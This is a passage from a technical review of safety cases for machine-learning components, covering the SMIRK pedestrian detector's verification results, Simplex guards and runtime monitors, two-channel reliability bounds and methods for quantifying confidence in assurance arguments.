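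| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone reports too many false pedestrians, about half of which are pyramids. The check rejects all the geometric shapes, including the pyramids. Most of the remaining false detections are distant children whose predicted boxes overlap too little with the correct ones, so braking for them would be right. The largest error in detected position is 12.8 centimetres, and the limit is 50 centimetres.

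Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The specification requires that, in 99 percent of five-frame sequences, SMIRK miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. The test allowed 3 percent of sequences to fail instead of 1 percent. SMIRK fails the requirement as written when the check is on, and exceeds the limit on false detections when it is off.

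The check also rejects real people. It adds 2,762 missed frames, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them show the construction worker. Because the three people in the verification data went through the same scenarios, about 29,000 of the frames within 50 metres should show him. SMIRK therefore misses him in about 9 percent of these frames, above the 7 percent limit that it meets on average, probably because nobody in the training data looked like him. SMIRK detects the child much more reliably, in 99.4 percent of frames within 80 metres.

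Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter and leaves the braking to the driver. This policy prevents false braking, but it could stop SMIRK from braking for a construction worker whom the detector has detected correctly. The check is also unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and ran each again with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, it always recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car slowed from 11 m/s to 3 m/s before one collision, but barely slowed from 16 m/s before the other. Even if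 the 50 pedestrian runs had been random encounters, the zero-failure formula would only show with 95 percent confidence that SMIRK fails to brake in at most about 6 percent of encounters.

### What "Ergo, SMIRK is safe" means

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" presents SMIRK's safety as a conclusion from premises, but the top claim in its argument is only that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its allocated safety requirements within the ODD, assuming those requirements are correct. This claim does not cover real roads, and the verification results cast doubt on it even in the simulator.

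Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. Apart from moving clouds, almost nothing in their scenes varies unless they add it, so the detector has seen very few things that might be mistaken for a person. All the simulated pedestrians share one radar signature. The team has not systematically analysed how the argument would carry over to a real car. In the project's documentation, RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard. RISE warns people never to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

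The team could repair the case by either justifying the 3 percent limit or improving the system until it meets the original one. It could also add construction workers to the training data, but it would then need different people for verification, because construction workers would no longer be unfamiliar to the system. A larger ODD would require more work of the same kind. The MoreSMIRK dataset, which AI Sweden hosts, adds 104 sequences with several pedestrians, a situation that the existing argument does not cover.

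### Driving systems that follow spoken or written instructions

In SMIRK, one network recognises pedestrians and ordinary software decides when to brake. A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines these tasks. It takes camera images and plain-language instructions, and produces driving actions and a verbal explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes argument patterns for such systems and tries them on SimLingo, which drives in a simulator using only a camera.

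Their main concern is that a passenger might give a dangerous instruction, such as telling the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. They start with the car industry's usual hazard analysis and work out what a dangerous instruction would lead to in each of nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

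The analysis leads to two argument patterns, one for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but never reach its destination. Engineers divide each claim by situation until they can support the parts with evidence.

Deciding which instructions are dangerous is the difficult part because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the danger depends heavily on context. Reversing may be fine in an empty car park but deadly outside a school. A test needs a reliable judgement about each combination of instruction and scene, and people can phrase instructions in countless ways. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work. Their patterns can organise the evidence for SimLingo's safety, but they do not show that SimLingo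 rejects dangerous instructions often enough.

Using a single network to turn camera images into control commands also makes several AMLAS steps harder. Engineers cannot require the network to detect a pedestrian in 95 percent of frames if it does not report pedestrians. They can still require the car to stop in time, which is more closely related to the hazard than any bounding-box score. But testing that requirement produces much less evidence from the same amount of simulation. The SMIRK team could score its detector on more than 200,000 separate images, while its tests of the whole system produced 76 results.

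Failures are also harder to explain with a single network. If SMIRK hits someone, its engineers can find out whether the radar, the detector, the out-of-distribution check or the brakes were at fault. They can also prove properties of the braking software separately, which is harder with a single network. The accuracy of the training data is harder to define too, because good drivers may slow down at different moments, whereas a box around a pedestrian is either right or wrong.

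Designers can recover some of this by training the network to report pedestrians as an additional output, but they would then need evidence that the driving depends on those reports. They would need similar evidence for the verbal explanations, because a car might announce that it is slowing for a pedestrian when something else in the image caused it to brake.

Some newer systems also depend on models that other companies maintain. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that a supplier may update such a model outside the system owner's control. The owner would then have a safety case for a model no longer in use.

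### Components that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a component tries actions and learns from a reward function, which scores the results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning as AMLAS-RL. Its example is a delivery vehicle that learns to navigate to a goal.

The stages are harder to separate for reinforcement learning. In ordinary AMLAS, engineers settle the data before they train the model. A reinforcement learner produces its own data as it explores, and the reward function affects what it explores. If the designers penalise collisions heavily, for example, the vehicle may avoid narrow passages and learn little about them. A change to the reward in the fourth stage can therefore undermine the data argument from the third. A trial with a physical robot trained in simulation is still future work.

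The original AMLAS has also been useful for reinforcement learning. Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the hardest part was defining unsafe treatment and how the system might contribute to it. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work that out together.

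### Diligence and failure rates

Critics often object that methods like AMLAS show how carefully people worked, not how often the product will fail. Engineers distinguish between process evidence, such as review records and development logs, and product evidence, such as test results for the finished component. Strigini and Povyakalo's objection to supplier records also applies here, because nobody knows how to convert a set of precautions into a failure rate.

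SMIRK supports the criticism. The team completed every stage, and reviewers formally inspected both the requirements and the data specification. The final case still contained a relaxed limit and a high miss rate for construction workers. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but these uses mainly show that engineers can apply the method. To find out whether it makes components safer, researchers would have to compare the failure rates of similar components built with and without it.

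Paterson and colleagues reply that AMLAS is for assuring safety, which is different from making claims about reliability or performance. A failure rate means little until engineers know what each failure leads to. In SMIRK, for example, a badly drawn box around a child counts as a false detection, although braking would be correct. AMLAS also includes product evidence, because its verification stage tests the finished model against numerical limits.

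This reply is only partly convincing. The stop-sign example begins with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so the safety claim depends on a rate. The verification data alone cannot establish that rate, because they overrepresent difficult cases by design. Yu and colleagues mention an extension, AMLAS-r, that focuses on reliability.

Process evidence is most valuable when it shows that the product evidence is valid. A failure rate is not valid if the developers trained on the test images or the annotators missed the same people as the camera. The test results alone may not reveal either problem, but records of who collected the data, who labelled them and who had access to them can. Good records also let outsiders check the conclusions. Outsiders can see the problem with the construction worker only because Borg and colleagues published separate results for different groups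 of pedestrians.

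## Guards, monitors and backup channels

SMIRK's detector went through every stage of AMLAS, yet with its out-of-distribution check switched on it missed the construction worker in about 9 percent of close-range frames. Engineers can respond by improving the network, or by designing the rest of the car so that a miss does less harm. In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance of the ML component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. In the dependability perspective, they give the component little or no credit in the safety case and surround it with guards. A guard, or runtime monitor, is a separate mechanism that checks a component during operation and can override it or trigger a safe response.

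### How much credit to give the network

Nobody can yet show that a large network is free of dangerous faults, and no feasible test can support a failure rate of one in a billion. A guard avoids both problems because it only has to assess the system's current situation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays within a permitted block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can establish where the aircraft is, and conventional guidance can turn it back at the boundary. The safety case then depends on that equipment and not on how well the network flies the aircraft.

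In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) make the best case for assuring the component itself. They worked for EASA, the European aviation regulator, and for Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a neural network to spot other aircraft. They point out that the safe response may be the hardest part to design. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway is in danger. Recognising an unsafe situation can also take as much perception as the original task. If the monitor becomes that complex, they argue, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the monitored component. Even a perfect monitor only reveals failures and does not help the component perform its function.

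Daedalean had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for many perception tasks. The argument is weak for the aircraft in its block of airspace, because the monitor is simple and turning back is safe.

Most designs lie between the two extremes, on a spectrum that Bloomfield and Rushby define by how much credit the safety case takes for the ML component. Suppose a car may fail to brake for at most one pedestrian in 100,000. If its safety case takes no credit for the network, the backup must meet that target alone. If the case takes credit for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the backup must catch 99 percent of the pedestrians the network misses. That is harder than catching 99 percent of all pedestrians, because the ones the network misses are often hard for any sensor to detect.

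### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to try out new, complex controllers on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It suits learned controllers for the same reason. The complex controller proposes an action, and a checker determines whether the system could still be brought to safety afterwards. If so, a switch passes the action on; otherwise, it hands control to a simple backup, which stays in control until the system is well out of danger.

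The complex controller doesn't have to be a neural network. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes the same pattern, and Cima and colleagues note that one of its examples treats a human pilot as the complex controller. In that example, the monitor takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

The switching boundary depends on what the backup can do. Suppose the backup in the braking car brakes as hard as possible. At 40 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop, including the half-second delay, so it is recoverable if the gap ahead is at least that long. But a checker that switches at 14.4 metres may switch too late. If it checks ten times a second, and the complex controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the car may cover 1.1 metres and reach 11.4 m/s before the next check. From that speed it needs 15.0 metres to stop. The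 checker therefore has to switch when the gap falls below 16.1 metres.

On a wet road the boundary moves out to 23.1 metres. A checker that cannot detect whether the road is wet must always use the longer distance, so it will brake hard unnecessarily on dry roads. A better backup or better information about the road lets the complex controller drive more of the time.

For systems with more complicated motion, engineers can derive a formula for the boundary of the safe region in advance or do the analysis while the system runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes formulas based on barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones. These formulas cover only one control period ahead, so they are quick to evaluate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical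 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) discusses real-time reachability, in which the computer calculates every state the system could reach in the near future and must finish before the next decision is due.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases the safety case entirely on the backup and the decision module, which combines the checker and the switch, so no guarantee about the complex controller is needed. Engineers must prove that the backup keeps the system safe when it takes over in any state inside the boundary, and that the checker always acts before the system crosses that boundary, even with the largest sensor error they allow for. The switch must work even when the complex controller has crashed or is overloading the computer. All of these proofs also depend on assumptions about the world, such as tyre grip.

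Designers can easily neglect the mechanism that switches control between channels. Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence* describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because some of the aircraft's tanks were critically low on fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft gave control to whichever seemed healthier. Both had faults, and the one it chose could not send commands. Further backups stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

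### Multiplying a failure rate by a probability of imperfection

At Sizewell B, either the software-based protection system or its hardwired backup can shut the reactor down. The software contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. The hardwired system is much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out what an assessor can claim for such a pair.

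Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let p_A be channel A's pfd, and let p_B be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B.

The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the probability of system failure becomes the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

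If channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this at 99 percent confidence by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 failure-free demands. Demonstrating channel A's 1 in 1,000 figure takes only about 4,600, and the evidence for channel B comes mainly from analysis and proof.

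Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be a mistake, because both may fail on the same demands. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel then has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, and multiplying the two gives one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently within the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, which is 1 in 10,000. The correct formula adds to the product the covariance of the two channels' difficulty, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both, but assessors rarely know its value.

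The bound with p_B has its own conditions. There must be a serious possibility that channel B is perfect, which a single critical failure in testing would rule out. Each channel must be able to make the system safe by itself, with very little machinery connecting the two. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the plant. If they did, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018, and if they didn't, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64 percent more than the product of the averages. For this reason, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper on such pairs by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, credits the earlier result with overcoming only "some of the difficulties" of dependence.

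Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared doubts by adding a term C, the probability of a mistake that defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a faulty shared sensor:

system pfd ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which is also the limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. This value doubles the bound in the example above to 1 in 50,000. Improving either channel could at best bring the bound back down to 1 in 100,000, because C would remain.

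A second channel also adds false alarms if either channel can stop the system. Rushby shows that the two channels' probabilities of causing a needless stop add together. A needless reactor shutdown is expensive, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause the kind of accident that the second channel was meant to prevent.

For the braking car, channel A could be the neural network, since testing could feasibly demonstrate a pfd of 1 in 1,000. But channel B would have to be a simple system with a 99 percent chance of never missing a pedestrian anywhere in the ODD, and nobody knows how to build one.

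### Guards that have to see

A guard needs accurate information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish an autonomous system's local model, which records where objects are, from its domain model, which describes how they move. Engineers can write a car's domain model from physics, and the guard can check any proposed manoeuvre against it. But if a neural network builds the local model and leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. Several published guards for driverless cars, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, have this weakness when they use the main system's local model.

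Changing the task may remove the need for perception. For example, a shuttle bus on a fenced track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. Where that is impossible, engineers can use a crude guard without ML, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, many of which were not forward collisions.

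One proposal borrows the layered protection of nuclear plants, in which a limitation system intervenes early so that the plant seldom needs its emergency shutdown. In the example given, a car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard can't identify the object and will brake violently when the car gets close. A middle layer with its own ML perception can't identify the object either, but it changes lanes early enough to avoid emergency braking. The middle layer's assurance is weak, but the safety case relies on it only to make emergency braking rare. This division of labour is convincing for hazards that the emergency guard can detect, but the case still depends on ML for the others.

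### Diverse sensors and networks

Two perception systems can check each other if they use different sensors, training data or network designs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of diverse networks are usually more reliable than their members, but it is hard to establish how much more reliable a particular combination is. If a camera and a laser system each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, they might both miss as few as 1 in a million or as many as 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating the lower figure at 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million encounters, the same number as for a single system.

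Some situations are hard for every sensor. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any set of test data would have included such an event. Developers seem to keep finding new rare cases like this one, no matter how many they have already collected.

Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing aircraft with more varied checks. A neural network finds the centreline of the runway. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision algorithm gives a very different result from the network. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but its developers did not trust it to enforce safety. This variety is possible because a painted line is easy to describe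 and the aircraft's position can be measured in other ways, neither of which is true of a pedestrian.

Designers also have to decide what happens when two perception systems disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it will also brake for the false alarms of both. Merging their reports can introduce new errors, as it did in the Uber crash. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a single local model that predicts what each sensor should detect next. Suppose a vehicle that the car has been tracking disappears. The model did not predict this, so the system looks for an explanation, such as a white lorry that has come between the two vehicles and is hard to see against the clouds. The car can then slow down or change lanes before any sensor confirms the lorry. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in this design.

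### Micro-ODDs and checkable outputs

A simple guard can work well if it covers only a narrow range of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a range a micro-ODD and propose giving each one its own guard. In dense traffic, a forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On an open motorway, the guard could use cameras and conventional software to look further ahead and reduce speed gently. Another component has to recognise which micro-ODD the car is in and select the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI. The changeover deserves close attention because a car that reaches the back of a traffic jam at 110 km/h passes from one micro-ODD to the other in a few seconds.

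The case for a guard is stronger when it can check an output without repeating the work that produced it. Lean checks AI-written proofs this way. Similarly, a short program can calculate whether a car's planned path keeps a safe distance from every object in the local model. But a guard can check the claim "there is no pedestrian ahead" only by looking again, which repeats the original perception task.

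Rules based on general knowledge can provide a partial check on a network's output. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a network reports a bicycle on a motorway, and a rule-based system overrides it because bicycles are not allowed there. The object may be a picture of a bicycle on the back of a lorry, but it could also be a lost cyclist, whom the override would put in great danger. A safer system would respond to the contradiction by slowing the vehicle and checking again.

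### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Engineers who cannot check an output directly can look for signs that it is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating under its intended conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values or outputs for signs that it is making a mistake.

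They built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The ODD monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is within the normal approach path.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor records the range of values in the network's last layer when it detects training runways correctly, and rejects detections that fall outside those ranges.

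The monitors run in that order. The test data include 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data, and copies of each image with 15 kinds of damage, such as three levels of added fog. The ODD monitor cannot detect this damage because the recorded position stays the same. The training data also needed a position check, because only 64 percent of the 12,212 images supplied for training were inside the approach path.

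An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. A network may locate a runway in lighting that was absent from its training data, and may miss one in an image much like those it trained on. This invented example shows the consequences for 10,000 images.

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,740 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar image | 160 | 40 |

Suppose an out-of-distribution monitor works perfectly, rejecting all 200 unfamiliar images and no others. It would still miss 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and reject 160 correct ones. Dario and colleagues therefore score every monitor by the errors it catches, the errors it lets through and the correct outputs it rejects. How well it recognises unfamiliar images matters only insofar as it improves those results.

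*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports false-alarm and detection figures for FAME, a monitor for a network that detects pedestrians. In 100 normal driving scenarios, FAME raised no false alarms. In 100 runs under degraded conditions, the network failed its safety requirement 31 times without giving any sign of trouble, and FAME caught 29 of those failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 consecutive frames. FAME follows objects over time, so it detected that a pedestrian close to the car had vanished without leaving the area.

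These results are good, but the samples are small. At 95 percent confidence, FAME might miss up to 19 percent of such failures and raise false alarms in up to 3 percent of normal runs. Its rule also flags only pedestrians who disappear after the network has detected them at least once, so it misses any pedestrian the network never detects.

Reducing one kind of error often increases another. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check, for example, removed most false detections but also rejected real people. Even a tiny false alarm rate matters if a monitor can trigger braking. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly brakes on one frame in a million does so about once every nine hours of driving. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for guarded systems, list overzealous guards as a defeater because they can make the wider system unsafe.

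### Uncertainty estimates

Many networks give a confidence score with each output, and a monitor can reject outputs with low scores. The scores are useful as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. Cima and colleagues report that researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, but that larger networks and newer training methods have since made calibration worse. Developers can correct the scores after training, using a separate set of labelled data. The correction holds only for inputs like those data, so the scores may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, where a monitor needs them.

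Another approach is to alter the input and check whether the output changes. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that alters the features that most influenced an output and measures how often the network produces the same output again. An unstable output deserves less trust, but a stable one may still be wrong, because a network can be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar scene. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using such checks only alongside other guards.

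*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds information about the surroundings to runtime safety assurance for a self-parking car. The paper uses hazard analysis to identify conditions that affect the car's obstacle detector, such as fog, lighting and speed. A probabilistic model then combines measurements of these conditions with uncertainty about the network and its data. An algorithm also learns the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) from simulations, but an engineer should review them because the learned rules can conflict. In the paper's example, two rules have the same limits on lighting, fog and the angle of the sun, but one puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour.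 The paper's scale classes that rate as heavy rain.

### Spotting other aircraft

EASA and Daedalean applied these ideas to a camera system that looks for nearby aircraft, including those without equipment to broadcast their position. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles, and a neural network marks the aircraft in each tile. A conventional tracker links the detections over time and reports an object only after confirming it. The network processes single images and has no control over the aircraft, which keeps the learned part as small as possible. A simple rule also switches off the output below 300 feet, where traffic on the ground could cause false alerts.

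The system has to recognise images unlike those in its training data, but each tile consists of 786,432 numbers, far too many for ordinary statistical tests. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few quantities, such as brightness and contrast, or compressing it with an autoencoder. If the reduced values look wrong, the images do not match the expected distribution, but images with normal values may still differ in some way that the reduction discarded. The measurements should cover parts of the image separately, since a distant helicopter can occupy a single pixel.

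The study classifies the consequences of losing traffic detection when the system advises a pilot and when it guides an autonomous aircraft.

| Loss of traffic detection | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Warning given, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| No warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
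| No warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

A monitor that announces the loss helps most when a pilot is there to look out of the window. This classification assumes that pilots with the system stay as alert as pilots without it, which is doubtful because people tend to trust reliable automation too much.

A false target can also be catastrophic for the autonomous aircraft, which might dive to avoid it when close to the ground. Making a guard more cautious is therefore not enough to make it safe. Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor together need a high level of assurance, and that adding a separate backup should not lower the required level. They leave open whether future work could justify some credit for a backup. Outsiders cannot check how close the system comes to the required level, because the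 public version of the study omits the fault trees and the assigned assurance levels as confidential.

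## Measuring confidence and keeping the argument valid in service

Whether a safety case relies on the network or on a guard, someone has to judge if the argument is convincing enough to put the car on the road, and judge it again a year later. Some engineers want to express that judgement as a number.

Confidence in a claim is easy to confuse with the numbers inside the claim. If the claim is that a camera misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, that figure is a limit on the camera's miss rate, while an assessor's 95 percent confidence is how strongly the assessor believes the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of confidence to trust in a weather forecast. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days for which a forecaster predicts sun, people can be 95 percent confident in the next such forecast. Safety cases have no comparable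 track record, so confidence in them is usually a subjective probability.

An assessor's confidence in a claimed miss rate can be combined with the rate itself. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that the camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and knows nothing about the miss rate if that claim is false. In the worst case, the camera would then miss every pedestrian, so the chance that it misses the next one is at most 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1 percent. The assessor's doubt contributes about ten times as much to this bound as the claimed miss rate, so a weaker claim held with more confidence can be more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor who is 90 percent confident in a demanding reliability target might be 99 percent confident in a weaker one, which may be enough for the decision.

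### Twenty subclaims at 95 percent

Suppose the top claim rests on twenty subclaims, and the assessor is 95 percent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Without independence, the assessor can only add up the doubts. Twenty doubts of 5 percent add up to 100 percent, so the probability that all the subclaims are true could be as low as zero. That worst case would arise if exactly one subclaim were bound to be false and nobody knew which. If all twenty depended on the same assumption, they would be either all true or all false, and the probability that all are true would be 95 percent.

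The problem appears even in small arguments. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Each component needed 99.3 percent confidence to give 95 percent overall. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, work through a larger tree, four levels deep, in which every step has three subclaims and a side-claim. With 99 percent confidence in everything at the bottom, confidence at the top is below 8 percent. They consider such figures far too low for aircraft, which have a good safety record, partly because a flight control system recalculates its commands many times a second and so corrects many small errors that are fatal under the formula.

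In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Instead, they choose a formula based on why the argument has several subclaims. The table shows their results for three subclaims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Formula | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
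| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Successive steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded | Product of 90%, 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Separate cases with equal weight | Average | 85% |
| One subclaim covers everything the others cover | Highest value | 90% |
| Independent lines of support for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

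The choice of formula affects overall confidence more than a change of a few percentage points in any subclaim, and two of the formulas need care. The average is correct when exactly one of the separate cases will occur. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer it for operating conditions and for the components of a larger system, but a car has to work both by day and by night, so confidence that it is good enough in every condition cannot exceed the lowest confidence for any one condition. Here that limit is 80 percent, not the average of 85.

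The last row depends on the lines of support being independent. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 percent. Together they give 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90 percent, their confidence that the two methods are diverse, which gives just under 90 percent. This is too harsh, because even if the methods overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95 percent from testing.

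### Confidence in a claim and the weight of its evidence

High confidence can come from what an assessor believed before seeing any evidence. Confirmation measures separate the two. One, due to Keynes, compares the probability of the claim after the evidence with its probability before. Another, which Good and Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. (Both are usually written as logarithms.)

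Bloomfield and Rushby show why this matters using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which judgements depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. In their example, which uses invented probabilities, a program has a 98.5 percent chance of being correct before testing and a 99.5 percent chance after it passes its tests. But 33 percent of incorrect programs would also pass, compared with 98.5 percent of correct ones, so Good's ratio is only about 3. Passing the tests raises the odds that the program is correct from 66:1 to 197:1, and most of the confidence was there before testing.

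The weak point in the model is the test oracle, which often misses wrong answers. If the engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the share of incorrect programs that pass falls to 13 percent and the ratio rises to 7.5. The exact values mean little, but the exercise shows where better evidence would help most.

### Belief functions and conflicting experts

A probability of 50 percent can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) applies it to safety cases, with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An engineer might assign 0.7 to belief that the camera meets its target, 0.1 to disbelief and 0.2 to uncertainty. The claim's plausibility, the most that further evidence could raise belief to, is then 0.9.

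Dempster's rule combines the opinions of independent sources. It multiplies the values they assign, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest to add up to 1. When the sources disagree strongly, the rule can assign high confidence to an explanation that all of them thought very unlikely. Suppose two experts investigate why a camera missed a pedestrian. One assigns 99 percent to glare, the other assigns 99 percent to a damaged lens, and each assigns the remaining 1 percent to a labelling mistake. The labelling mistake is the only explanation both experts consider possible, so the rule gives it 100 percent.

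*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) discusses an example of this kind that Lotfi Zadeh raised in 1984. Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders, replied that the answer is right if both experts are perfectly reliable, but that real experts seldom are. Allowing for unreliability does help. If each expert is only 90 percent reliable, a tenth of each opinion becomes uncommitted. Glare and the lens then get about 47 percent each, the labelling mistake gets 1 percent, and 5 percent stays uncommitted. But someone has to choose the 90 percent, and the *Framework* paper objects that under the theory this choice must ignore what the experts actually said, even though their flat contradiction is surely a reason to trust them less.

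### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, but connects them to counts. After r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Suppose a camera detects all 20 pedestrians in a short test. Belief is then 0.91 and uncertainty is 0.09. After 1,992 detections and 8 misses, belief is 0.995, disbelief is 0.004 and uncertainty is 0.001. An assessor turns an opinion into a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. With a share of one half, the short test gives 21/22, which matches the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule for track records. The opinion is thus a Bayesian estimate that also shows the amount of evidence.

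The formulas produce an opinion about whether the camera will detect the next pedestrian, not about whether its detection rate is high enough. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) blurs this distinction. The paper derives a belief of 0.956 in a claim about a detector's performance from a test in which the detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The same test would justify near certainty that the detector meets a requirement to find 90 percent of cones, and near certainty that it fails a requirement to find 99 percent.

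### Counterexamples and a reply

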